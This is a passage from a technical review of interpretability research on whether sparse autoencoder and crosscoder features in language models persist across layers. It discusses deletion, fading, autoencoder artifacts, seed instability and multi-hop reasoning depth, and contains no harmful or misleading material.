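Balcells and colleagues chose the correlation threshold of 0.95 by showing a person random pairs of latents with GPT-3.5's descriptions. They started at 0.5 and adjusted the threshold according to whether the pairs seemed equivalent. But the descriptions are often wrong. For instance, GPT-3.5 described a latent for the words "pad" and "pads" as being about padding or cushioning, although its correlation with a latent for flat objects such as writing pads is 0.99. Errors like this make equivalent latents look different,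 which would push the threshold up. In the paper's random samples, a pair with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.49 has almost identical descriptions, both about seriousness and urgency.

The result also needs a baseline. Two SAEs trained on the same layer often share fewer than half of their latents, so some of the apparent turnover between layers could come from differences between the SAEs rather than changes in the model's features. Applying the same 0.95 threshold to two SAEs trained on one layer would measure this effect.

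*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same SAEs for GPT-2 small with a much looser test and got very different results. It compared directions and counted any pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 as a match. Between layers 0 and 1, 87% of latents had no match. At the next step only 16% had none, and at later steps 60 to 70% of latents persisted. In Gemma 2 2B, 83% had no match at the first step and 52% at the second, but fewer than 5% had none in later layers.

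This test is probably too loose. In Pythia-70m, the typical latent has a neighbour almost that similar in its own dictionary, so a match at the next layer could easily be a related feature rather than the same one. Gemma's stream has more dimensions, so a similarity of 0.3 is less likely to arise by chance there. The true rate of turnover is probably somewhere in the wide range between the results of the two tests.

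Cho and colleagues also found that persistence depends on the kind of feature. Single-token latents respond to one word and its variants. Between layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 small, the similarity of these latents to their matches was 10.7 standard deviations above chance, compared with 4.0 for other latents. The most persistent pairs were mostly latents for names such as "Cruz" and "Matt". Together with the panic example, this suggests that a feature for the token itself may last for many layers while features that depend on context appear and disappear over those layers.

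But even single-token latents change between layers. Layer 0 has 331 of them and layer 1 has only 17, so most of those at layer 0 have no equally specific successor, even where layer 1 has a latent with a similar direction.

### Are the missing features in the SAE's error?

A latent could lack a match because the next layer's SAE has no latent for its feature. The feature would then still be in the stream but missing from the SAE's reconstruction, and so it would be part of the reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues tested this in four steps:

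1. They selected latents whose necessity was below 0.4 with every latent at the next layer.
2. They found tokens on which these latents were active.
3. On each of these tokens, they encoded and decoded the next layer's vector with that layer's SAE, and subtracted the result from the original vector to get the error.
4. They took the dot product of this error with the direction of the latent that had disappeared.

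Suppose a latent with direction d has an activation of 3 at layer 5. If the stream at layer 6 still contains 3d and the SAE there cannot represent any of it, the SAE's reconstruction error should contain about 3d. Over many tokens, the dot product of this error with d should rise with the latent's activation at layer 5. Balcells and colleagues saw no such trend in their plots. They concluded that the features no longer exist at the next layer, possibly because they have split or merged.

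This is evidence against one explanation, that the feature keeps its direction and the SAE fails to capture it. But the feature could also keep its direction while the SAE reconstructs it from other latents. If two latents at layer 6 have directions that add up to d, the SAE can use them to rebuild 3d exactly, leaving no error. Training makes this more likely because it pushes the SAE to reduce the error with some combination of latents. The dot product would also fail to detect a feature that had turned to a new direction.

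The result also depends on which latents are tested. In the last row of the table, the later latent is active on every token where the earlier one is, but also on many others, so the necessity is only 0.33. The test would count the earlier latent as having disappeared, although it has merged into a broader one. The test leaves out latents like those in the second and third rows because their necessity is 1, even though they count as disappearing under the 0.95 threshold. A null result for the selected latents is therefore weak evidence about most of the others.

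A better test of whether information disappears would be to train a probe on the vectors at layer 6 to predict whether a given latent was active at layer 5. If the probe failed, even with plenty of examples, that would be good evidence that the feature was short-lived. If it succeeded, the information would still be present at layer 6, even if the latent had disappeared.

### How later blocks cancel what earlier ones wrote

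The clearest example of deletion comes from an attention head in the first of GELU-4L's four blocks. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* measures how much of the head's output remains at each later point in the residual stream by taking the dot product of the stream with that output and dividing by the output's squared length. The result is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if the stream has no component in the output's direction.

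The ratio stays close to 1 until the end of the second block and then drops to 0.12 after the attention part of the third. Six of the eight heads in that block write in the opposite direction, and together they remove about 91% of the original output. When the researchers removed the first head's output from the information that these heads copy, the ratio remained at 0.91. So the later heads read the first head's output and cancel it.

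This shows that a transformer can learn to delete a write after two layers, but the case may not be typical. The first head's apparent effect on the prediction is much the same when it receives unrelated text, so at least part of what the head writes may be nearly constant rather than a feature of the input.

Cancellation is more widespread in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next one adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the cosine similarity between the two averaged about −0.2 and was sometimes as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not cancel on average. The cancellation was absent at the start of training and strongest in the first two thirds of the layers in the trained models.

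Patrawala and colleagues propose that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. The stream would then contain a mixture of temporary candidates and lasting features. They admit that immediate deletion seems inefficient, because only one layer can use a feature before it is deleted.

With an average of −0.2, the second write removes only a fifth of the first if the two have the same length. This could mean that the next layer deletes one in five features completely or that it weakens all of them by a fifth. Only complete deletion would make features short-lived. Patrawala and colleagues favour selective deletion because they found that a layer cancels changes in some directions and reinforces them in others.

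*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) gives a different explanation. Many recent models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies one reading of the stream by a gate. The usual gate functions are slightly negative, rather than zero, when the gate is closed. With the common SiLU function, an input of −1 gives a gate value of about −0.27. If a neuron's output direction is similar to the direction it reads, a closed gate makes it subtract a little of what it read. Most gates are closed on any given token, so together these neurons shrink much of what is in the stream.

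To measure this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed what the previous layer had written from the next MLP's input and recorded how the MLP's output changed. On average, gated MLPs weakened a written direction by 15 to 46% of its size, though between a fifth and a third of individual directions grew stronger. The MLPs weakened a write taken from a different token by at least as much, so the weakening was not specific to what the previous layer had just written for that token.

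A training experiment also supports the view that the leak causes the cancellation. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function, and the average similarity between neighbouring writes rose from −0.184 to +0.021. After the same extra training with an unchanged gate, it was −0.170. Cancellation between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence that the model is selectively removing particular features.

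The net loss is also fairly small, because attention and the MLP write some of the same content back. Going by the figures for the five gated models with the strongest cancellation, 76 to 87% of a write remains along its own direction after the next layer. Two layers later, the average similarity is close to zero, so little further cancellation occurs. A typical write therefore does not disappear completely, though some features may, since these figures are averages.

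Results from GPT-2 are another reason to doubt that this kind of cancellation explains single-layer activity. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that neighbouring layers in GPT-2 reinforce each other on average. Yet the multi-layer SAE gave similar heatmaps for GPT-2 small and other models, and Balcells and colleagues found such high turnover in GPT-2 small.

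Deletion also doesn't fit well with where latents disappear. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, most layers in the first half tend to write against the existing stream, and layers in the second half tend to strengthen it. If deletion were the main reason that latents disappear, turnover should be highest in the first half, but in GPT-2 small it is highest in later layers. This is only a hint, because the two models are very different.

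### How a write fades as the stream grows

An earlier write can also lose influence without any cancellation, because its share of the rescaled stream shrinks as the stream grows. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the model. After n layers, the share of an unchanged write is

1 ÷ 1.045ⁿ

of what it was. The share halves after ln 2 ÷ ln 1.045 ≈ 15.7 layers, or about a third of the model's depth. Growth is steady from about layer 5 to layer 41, and over those 36 layers the share falls to about a fifth.

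The stream may grow because fading is easier to learn than deletion. To delete a write exactly, a block has to add the write's negative at the right length, but it receives only the rescaled stream and can't measure the original length directly. Making new writes slightly larger avoids this problem. The growth rate varies between models. GPT-2 small's stream grows faster, while in some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, the stream gets shorter over part of the model's depth.

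At 4.5% per layer, fading is much too slow to explain why a latent would be active at only one layer. A write's share would halve in a single layer only if the stream doubled in length. Fading could help explain why a feature is gone after 20 or 30 layers.

GPT-2 XL also depends on writes made many layers earlier. When each part of a block receives only what a window of the most recent layers wrote, the model's loss is close to 9 with the shortest window, compared with about 3.1 normally. The loss falls most steeply as the window grows from 10 to 25 layers. Part of this improvement comes from the early blocks, which are unaffected once the window covers all the layers before them. But if features rarely lasted more than a layer or two, and later layers needed only the latest ones, a window of a few layers should have been enough.

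## The view that single-layer activity comes from the autoencoder

A latent can switch off while its feature is still in the residual stream with the same direction and strength. An SAE is trained to rebuild vectors from a limited number of latents, and the training objective doesn't depend on whether it uses the same latents from layer to layer. Some of the single-layer activity could therefore come from the SAE rather than the model.

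### Competition for 32 places

In the multi-layer SAE, a latent is active at a layer only if its encoder output is among the 32 largest there. Suppose a latent for French text has these outputs on one token:

| Layer | Encoder output | 32nd-largest output | Rank | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 35 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 31 | 1.00 |

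The output changes by only 2%, but at layer 6 five other latents rise above this one, so TopK sets it to zero. On a heatmap, the feature would seem to vanish and then come back.

Training does little to prevent this. The standardised vectors in Pythia-70m have a squared length of about 512, so dropping a latent with an activation of 1 adds only about 0.002 to the FVU.

Competition mainly affects latents near the cut-off, but these can make up most of the latents observed. For example, if 23 latents stay active at every layer of a 24-layer model on one token, and the other nine places go to different latents at each layer, then 216 latents are active at only one layer. These are 90% of the token's latents, even though the persistent latents fill 72% of the places at each layer.

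If every token were like this, and each latent's activity over the whole text were spread evenly over the layers, the one-token ratio would be 9.6%, within the range that Lawson and colleagues measured. The ratio is this low because it ignores the strength of activations. A latent that is barely in the top 32 at one layer counts as much as one with a large activation at all 24. With a ratio of 1%, the bottom of the range, each token could have only about six persistent latents.

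Comparing latents' ranks across layers would be more informative than counting active latents. For the 32 latents active at layer 5, one could count how many are still active at layer 6 and record the ranks of the others. A latent that has dropped to rank 35 was probably displaced by other latents, while one at rank 3,500 has stopped detecting anything. Lawson and colleagues have published their code and trained SAEs, so this should be fairly easy to check.

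The experiments used values of k from 16 to 512. Measured across 10 million tokens, latents were active at more layers when k was larger, at least up to a point, as expected if competition had been switching them off. But a larger k also gives every latent more activations, which makes it easier to pass the 10,000-token threshold at each layer.

### Adding an adjective

Latents also switch off easily in SAEs that don't fix the number of active latents. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put a noun into the sentence "This is a ___" and then added up to five adjectives before it. Typically, 20 to 60% of the noun's latents switched off on that word, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. The share grew with each adjective.

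With TopK, some of this instability is unavoidable, because a new latent can become active only if another becomes inactive. But Bolik and colleagues found similar trends across several types of SAE, including JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own threshold. They also trained SAEs on artificial vectors made from known features. When they combined two features, sufficiently wide SAEs kept most of the latents for each, so the instability isn't inevitable.

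Bolik and colleagues then applied each layer's SAE to the earlier layers of the longer prompt. In the middle of the model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at some earlier layer. About 80% of these had encoder outputs near zero on the noun at the layer where they were missing, and few had strongly negative outputs. They take the earlier activity as a sign that the model still uses many of the lost latents.

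The evidence for that is fairly weak. For a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5, "near zero" means anything from −0.5 to 0.5. This includes both a latent at 0.49, which has only just switched off, and one at 0, whose feature may be entirely absent. Adding an adjective also changes the noun's vector through attention, so some features may really have changed. The experiment shows that the set of active latents changes easily, but it doesn't show how much of the turnover between layers has the same cause.

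### No reward for continuity

The loss for the multi-layer SAE is the FVU of each vector plus a small term that discourages permanently unused latents. Neither part compares one layer with the next. If two sets of latents rebuild the vector at layer 6 equally well, training doesn't favour the set that was active at layer 5.

This doesn't leave the SAE free to switch latents at random, because the same encoder handles every layer. When the vector changes, a latent's output changes by the dot product of its encoder weights with the difference. If the encoder weights have length 1, the vectors are standardised, and the change is in a random direction, the output typically moves by about

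√(2 − 2c)

where c is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. For c = 0.9 this is 0.45. The average activation in Pythia-70m is about 2.1, so a random change of this size would remove latents near the cut-off but not a typical one. This is only a rough guide, since a few very large activations may raise the average, and blocks don't write in random directions.

To activate mostly different latents on similar vectors from two layers, an SAE probably needs latents that are sensitive to what differs between the layers. A large dictionary has room for them. Suppose French text has strength 1 along (1, 0, 0) at both layer 3 and layer 6, but always comes with 1.5 along (0, 1, 0) at layer 3 and 1.5 along (0, 0, 1) at layer 6. An SAE with a single latent for French needs a second active latent at each layer for the other component. An SAE with one latent along (1, 1.5, 0) and another along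 (1, 0, 1.5) needs only one active latent at each layer, so it can use another to represent something else. In this second SAE, no latent stays active from layer 3 to layer 6, even though the feature for French hasn't changed.

This is a form of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several specific ones. Lawson and colleagues used the similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour as a proxy for splitting, and found that it rises with dictionary size. Some of this rise would happen by chance, because the nearest-neighbour similarity of random directions in 512 dimensions would rise from about 0.14 for 512 latents to about 0.20 for 131,072.

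The check for duplicate latents would easily miss the two latents for French in the example, because their cosine similarity is only 0.31, not much above the average of 0.275 for nearest neighbours in Pythia-70m. So finding few near-copies doesn't rule out this view.

Drift in a feature's direction weakens the reply further. At the rough estimate for Pythia-70m of about 35 degrees per layer, a feature would turn about 70 degrees in two layers, and latents matching its directions before and after would have a cosine similarity of about 0.34. If each latent covered about two layers, the dictionary could contain several versions of the same feature without any near-copies. The pattern would then come from both the model, which turns the feature, and the SAE, which can't represent a turning feature with a single latent.

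One could test for splitting by training the SAE with a penalty for changes in activation between neighbouring layers. If latents then stayed active across more layers and the FVU hardly rose, much of the single-layer activity would be due to how the SAE was trained. If the FVU rose a lot, the model itself would be the more likely cause.

### Which layers does a crosscoder latent depend on?

Nobody seems to have tried that penalty, but *fmxcoders* reports a related experiment with crosscoders. A crosscoder latent has one activation for all layers, so it can't be active at one layer and inactive at another. Researchers can still examine which layers it helps reconstruct and which layers its activation depends on.

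The experiment used GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, with about 64 active per token, and received the residual stream after each of eight consecutive blocks in the middle of the model. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks, these were the third to the tenth.

Norm coherence measures how evenly a latent's decoder norms are spread over the layers:

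norm coherence = (sum of the decoder norms) ÷ (largest decoder norm)

Functional coherence measures how evenly the latent's activation depends on them. For each layer, one sets that layer's input vector to zero, leaves the others alone, and records the relative change in the latent's activation, averaged over tokens. Then

functional coherence = (sum of the changes) ÷ (largest change)

With eight layers, both run from 1, for a single layer, to 8, for all layers equally. Here is an invented example with four layers, in which the latent's normal activation is 2:

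| Layer | Decoder norm | Activation without this layer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0 |

The norm coherence is 3.4 and the functional coherence is 1.1. This latent helps reconstruct all four layers, but its activation depends almost entirely on the first.

Real crosscoders show a similar gap. In Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7 out of 8, while the average functional coherence was about 2. *fmxcoders* treats this as a failure of the standard crosscoder, which is supposed to find features that span layers.

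The proposed remedy, the factorized masked crosscoder or fmxcoder, makes two changes. In a standard crosscoder, a latent's weights at one layer are independent of its weights at the others. An fmxcoder builds all of them from a smaller set of shared components, so that adjusting a latent at one layer also affects it elsewhere. In the simpler of the two versions, the encoder weight for dimension j, latent i and layer n is

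E(j, i, n) = sum over r of W(j, r) × U(i, r) × V(n, r)

Each r combines a direction in the stream (W) with a pattern over layers (V), and U sets how much latent i uses that combination. The main results use a more flexible formula with the same purpose.

The other change is random masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero on each token, and the crosscoder must still rebuild all eight layers. About a third of tokens therefore have at least one layer missing, and a latent that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is masked.

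Functional coherence stayed at about 2 with either change alone and roughly doubled with both. On Gemma, the most coherent latents were active on words with related meanings, such as verbs of advocacy or US states and cities. The least coherent included latents for digits and closing brackets.

GPT-4o mini then judged whether each latent stood for a meaningful concept or a surface pattern, such as a type of character. These are the numbers of latents it classed as concepts:

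| Model | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 | 2,045 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 3,319 |

The gains are large, but surface latents still outnumber concept latents in all four models, and the number of surface latents rose in every model except Gemma. Crosscoders can vary from run to run, but the researchers trained each version only once per model. They also warn that the judge isn't always reliable at telling surface latents from concept latents.

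### Low functional coherence does not make a feature local

Suppose a feature has strength 1 at all eight layers and never changes direction. One crosscoder has a latent that detects the feature at layer 5 only, and another has a latent that averages the feature's strength over all eight layers. Both latents have an activation of 1 and reconstruct every layer perfectly. The first has a functional coherence of 1 and the second has 8, although the model and the feature are the same.

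If a feature persists across layers, a second layer gives the encoder little new information. Averaging over layers could help cancel interference from other features, but vectors at neighbouring layers are similar, so much of the interference is probably the same too. Persistent features might therefore produce low functional coherence.

The latents for digits are a good example. Whether a token is a digit is clear from the embedding, and single-token features are among the most persistent in GPT-2 small. The model therefore probably represents "this is a digit" at more than one of the eight layers, and the autoencoder's latent is likely active at only one because one layer is enough to detect it.

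The masking results fit this explanation. In Pythia-410M, raising the masking probability from 0 to 10% roughly doubled functional coherence, while the reconstruction error rose by only about 5%. If features were confined to one or two layers, forcing latents to rely on more layers should have raised the error more. The information was apparently available at other layers, but the crosscoder didn't have to use it when there was no masking.

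Higher functional coherence does not always make latents more useful. The researchers tested usefulness by picking the single best latent for each of six classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article. In Pythia-410M, the fmxcoder without masking had about half the functional coherence of the one with masking, but a higher average F1 score (74.3 versus 68.1).

The measure also has problems. The residual stream is never zero in normal use, so zeroing a layer creates an input unlike any that a standard crosscoder was trained on. It also removes the layer's average vector, which the encoder's bias normally balances, so a layer could seem important even if it contains nothing specific to the token. Fmxcoders, however, are trained on such inputs, because masking during training is the same operation as the test. A latent trained to be so insensitive to missing layers that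 zeroing each one produced a relative change of only 1% would still have the maximum functional coherence of 8.

The layers on which a latent depends can change a lot with the training method, even when the model and the quality of reconstruction barely change. This makes it more plausible that the autoencoder contributes to single-layer activity in the multi-layer SAE. It isn't direct evidence, though, because a multi-layer SAE encodes each layer separately, so its latents can't rely on one layer to detect a feature at another.

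### Different seeds, different latents

Even on a single layer, different training runs produce different sets of latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder weights.

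The SAEs shared 42% of their latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M, but only 30% for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times as large. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k both reduced the overlap, and TopK SAEs were less stable than SAEs that penalize total activation. Even with nine SAEs for the same MLP in Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

This is a serious problem for comparisons between separate SAEs. It may have inflated the turnover that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Balagansky and colleagues, who matched latents across layers of Gemma 2, may instead have understated turnover. The team that made those SAEs told Paulo and Belrose that they had all started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on this. Two latents that start with the same direction may well end up more similar than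 they otherwise would.

The problem is less serious for a multi-layer SAE, which has only one dictionary. Training with a different seed could change which latents exist, but seed differences can't explain why a given latent is active at layer 5 and inactive at layer 6. Still, one shouldn't conclude much from the layers at which any particular latent is active, because another run might not contain that latent.

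The unstable latents may also matter less to the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that latents that recur across seeds account for most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Together, however, they occupy low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds, as if the latents from different runs were different axes for the same space.

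The one-token ratio gives every latent equal weight, so unstable latents could strongly affect it. If most of the single-layer latents were unstable, the heatmaps would be weak evidence about the features that the model relies on. To test this, one could train two multi-layer SAEs with different seeds and recalculate the ratio using only the latents they share. One could also compare the subspaces spanned by the active latents at neighbouring layers, since a subspace might persist even when the individual latents change.

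### Very large activations

In many models, a few entries of the residual stream become enormous on certain tokens, often the first one in the text. Early MLPs write these massive activations, which cause attention heads to put much of their weight on those tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that because of these activations, a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. They call this direction PC1, for first principal component.

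TopK doesn't determine how an SAE should represent PC1. If PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and the vector to reconstruct is (10, 0), one latent along (1, 0) with an activation of 10 reconstructs it exactly. Two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of about 8.3, also reconstruct it, because their second components cancel. TopK limits the number of active latents but not the size of their activations, so it allows both solutions if the limit leaves room for a second latent. A penalty on total activation favours the single latent, whose total is 10 rather than about 16.7.

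SAEs trained with different seeds learn different sets of latents. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of SAEs for GPT-2 by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Adding a small penalty on total activation during training raised the share of top latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while hardly changing the number of active latents or the quality of reconstruction. A small change to the training objective can therefore greatly affect which latents an SAE learns.

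Massive activations could also affect the layers at which latents are active. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for 93 to 94% of the variance at one early layer and one middle layer, but only 11% at the last layer. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents are at least slightly aligned with PC1. On such a token, a multi-layer SAE might therefore replace nearly all of its active latents at the layers where the massive activation appears or disappears. Between those layers, the same latents could stay active for many layers, which is the opposite of what the heatmaps show.

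I doubt this explains much of the single-layer activity. The latents that cause the instability are only about 1% of those in use, and most tokens have no massive activations. Lawson and colleagues also standardised their vectors, and Delisle and Tan found that normalising vectors greatly reduces the influence of PC1 on the measured error. The short prompt may be an exception, because its first token is one of only about ten, while the training sequences had 2,048 tokens.

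The crosscoder results may be more vulnerable. When Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on two layers of Pythia-1.4B, only 2.7% of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run, but this rose to 93% when they removed PC1 from both layers. In the *fmxcoders* experiment, the standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M explained 98.6% of the variance, yet its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.87 with the original vectors. A few very large vectors that dominate the variance could produce this gap, so functional coherence is worth measuring again with PC1 removed.

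## Why a feature appears at different layers in different prompts

A latent of the multi-layer SAE is active at few layers on any one token, but those layers change from token to token. Lawson and colleagues found that this change accounts for 90 to 99% of a latent's spread over layers. Competition for the 32 places could cause some of it, but there are also reasons to expect the model to compute the same feature at different depths.

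A feature for musical instruments might appear at different layers in two invented prompts, "She tuned the cello" and "She tuned the bass". The word "cello" nearly always means an instrument, so the feature could be present from layer 1. "Bass" can also mean a fish, so recognizing it as an instrument depends on information from "tuned", which only attention can bring to the "bass" token. The feature might then appear at layer 4.

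A later start doesn't explain why a latent switches off again. Suppose the model has six layers and the feature, once present, stays at constant strength to the end. If its latent is active at layers 1 to 6 on "cello" and 4 to 6 on "bass", the one-token ratio would be roughly 70%, whereas Lawson and colleagues measured 1 to 10%. Variable timing therefore has to combine with something that keeps each period of activity short, such as drift, deletion or competition between latents.

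Attention can resolve ambiguities like this one well before the last layer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lepori and colleagues used tasks such as deciding whether "bank" means a financial institution or part of a river. The final answer was readable about halfway through the model.

### Questions with two steps

Some features can be computed only after others. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first find the performer, John Lennon, and then his wife, Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Lennon the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers at which each name appears.

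They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata. For each model, they removed those it could answer by a shortcut, for instance if it also completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then compared a few hundred questions that the model answered correctly with a few hundred that it got wrong even though it gave both facts correctly when asked for them separately.

To find out what a vector represents, they used a method called Patchscopes. It inserts the vector into a different prompt containing short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and lets the model continue. The model tends to follow the pattern by naming and describing whatever the vector represents. The table gives the first layer at which this worked, averaged over the questions that the models answered correctly.

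| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity, at the song title | Bridge entity, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

The bridge entity becomes readable 5 to 11 layers later at the last token than at the song title. This is good evidence that something close to a feature can appear at different layers. If a multi-layer SAE had a single latent for John Lennon, it would probably become active around layer 9 on "Imagine" and around layer 15 on "is". But Biran and colleagues didn't use an SAE, and Patchscopes can decode Lennon from both vectors even if they represent him with different directions.

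The method can also give the wrong layer. After the vector goes into the new prompt, the remaining layers still run, so a vector that represents only the song might produce the singer's name because those layers make the connection during the test. In that case the true layer would be later than the one in the table. The true layer could also be earlier, since the method found the bridge entity at the song title in only 46 to 75% of the correctly answered questions.

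The order of events at the last token is less clear than the order between tokens. In three of the LLaMA models, the answer became readable there before the bridge entity did, on average. This may not mean much, because each average includes only the questions where decoding worked, so the averages cover different sets of questions. Still, the result makes it hard to say that the last token must represent John Lennon before it can represent Yoko Ono.

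### Moving a later vector to an earlier layer

*Hopping Too Late* proposes that models get some two-step questions wrong because the first step finishes late, so the second has to happen in layers that may not contain the fact it needs. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average for questions the model got wrong and at layer 8.9 for those it got right. The delay was much smaller in some other models, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier for the questions they got wrong.

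Biran and colleagues also estimated when information leaves the song title for the last token, partly by blocking attention between the two over seven layers at a time. In LLaMA 3 8B, they first detected this at layer 10.2 for correct answers and at layer 7.5 for failures. For correct answers, blocking attention had to make the answer wrong, while for failures any change in the generated text was enough. On the failed questions, information seems to leave before the song title's vector represents the performer, although the looser test used for failures could easily detect something earlier.

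The more direct test is back-patching. Biran and colleagues recorded a token's vector at a later layer, then ran the same prompt again and replaced the token's vector at an earlier layer with the recorded one. For example, if the vector doesn't represent John Lennon until layer 20, moving it to layer 8 gives the model another twelve layers in which to identify his wife.

Biran and colleagues corrected between 32 and 66% of the failed questions by back-patching, depending on the model and on which of the two tokens they patched. They counted a question as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has about 500 combinations and an 80-layer model about 3,200, so some of the successes may be luck. They don't offer back-patching as a practical method, because one would have to know in advance which combination to use.

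Still, success on this scale suggests that the layer at which a feature appears can matter, and that early blocks can use at least some of what late vectors contain. That would be surprising if every direction had changed completely in between. For the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, the best results came from moving vectors from upper layers to lower ones. Because back-patching moves the entire vector, it can't show which features made the difference.

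### Do harder problems use later layers?

If inferences have to wait for their first steps, longer chains of reasoning should finish later. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* looked for this in Llama 3.1 70B and didn't find it. The researchers skipped one layer at a time on the earlier tokens of a text and measured how much this changed the later layers' output on the tokens that followed. From these effects they computed a depth score,

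depth score = (sum over layers of layer number × effect) ÷ (sum of the effects)

If only layers 10 and 30 had an effect, and layer 10's effect was three times as large, the score would be 15. A problem that depended more on layer 30 would have a higher score. But the score did not rise with the number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions, or with the difficulty level in MATH, a set of competition problems. The test used 20 examples for each level.

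The same study tested individual prompts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. To find out how deep into the model a token still mattered, it replaced the token's vector at one layer with an average vector that contained nothing specific to the prompt. In a simple arithmetic problem, all the tokens, including those for later steps, mattered until about the middle layer. If the model had worked through the steps in order, the tokens for later steps should have mattered until later layers than those for earlier steps.

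In Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues saw 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the list one after another. Different models may solve arithmetic differently, and two tokens can matter up to the same layer even if the model uses them for different things. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the transformer's design allows this.

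*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* similarly found that the proportion of a model's layers that contributed substantially was about the same for easy and hard tasks. The proportion was also no higher in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning.

These results are weaker evidence about features than about layers. A depth score describes everything a layer does, so if one feature appeared four layers later on hard questions and another four layers earlier, the score might not change. Curth and colleagues also objected that *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* averaged its measurements over many answer tokens and defined difficulty loosely.

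Their own experiment controlled difficulty more tightly. They generated short family stories in which each sentence gives one relationship, such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the last sentence stops just before the relationship that the model has to infer. They varied the number of relationships in the chain from 2 to 10, with 100 stories for each length. Since every answer is a single token, the model has to compute it in one pass through the layers.

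They used the logit lens to check at each layer whether the correct word was already the most likely one. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of the chain's length. In four of the larger ones (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), it began to rise several layers earlier for the easier stories. A feature such as "the answer is *daughter*" may therefore appear at different layers in these models depending on how much inference it requires. But the logit lens can only detect features in the form that affects the next word, so the model could have computed the relationship earlier and represented it in another direction.

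Some correct answers also disappeared by the final layer. Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on the ten-relationship stories reached 50% at intermediate layers but was only 10% at the final layer, where its top prediction was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suggest this happened because training had accustomed the model to a different prompt format.

They also tested when information moves between tokens. They changed one relationship in a story, for instance from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original vector at one token and one layer. If restoring it at the changed word brings back the original answer, the information has not yet moved to other tokens. In longer stories, the information moved at earlier layers. It usually reached the last token earlier too, but not when the stories had more varied relationships. So a longer chain doesn't delay everything, perhaps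 because moving some information sooner leaves more layers for the remaining steps.

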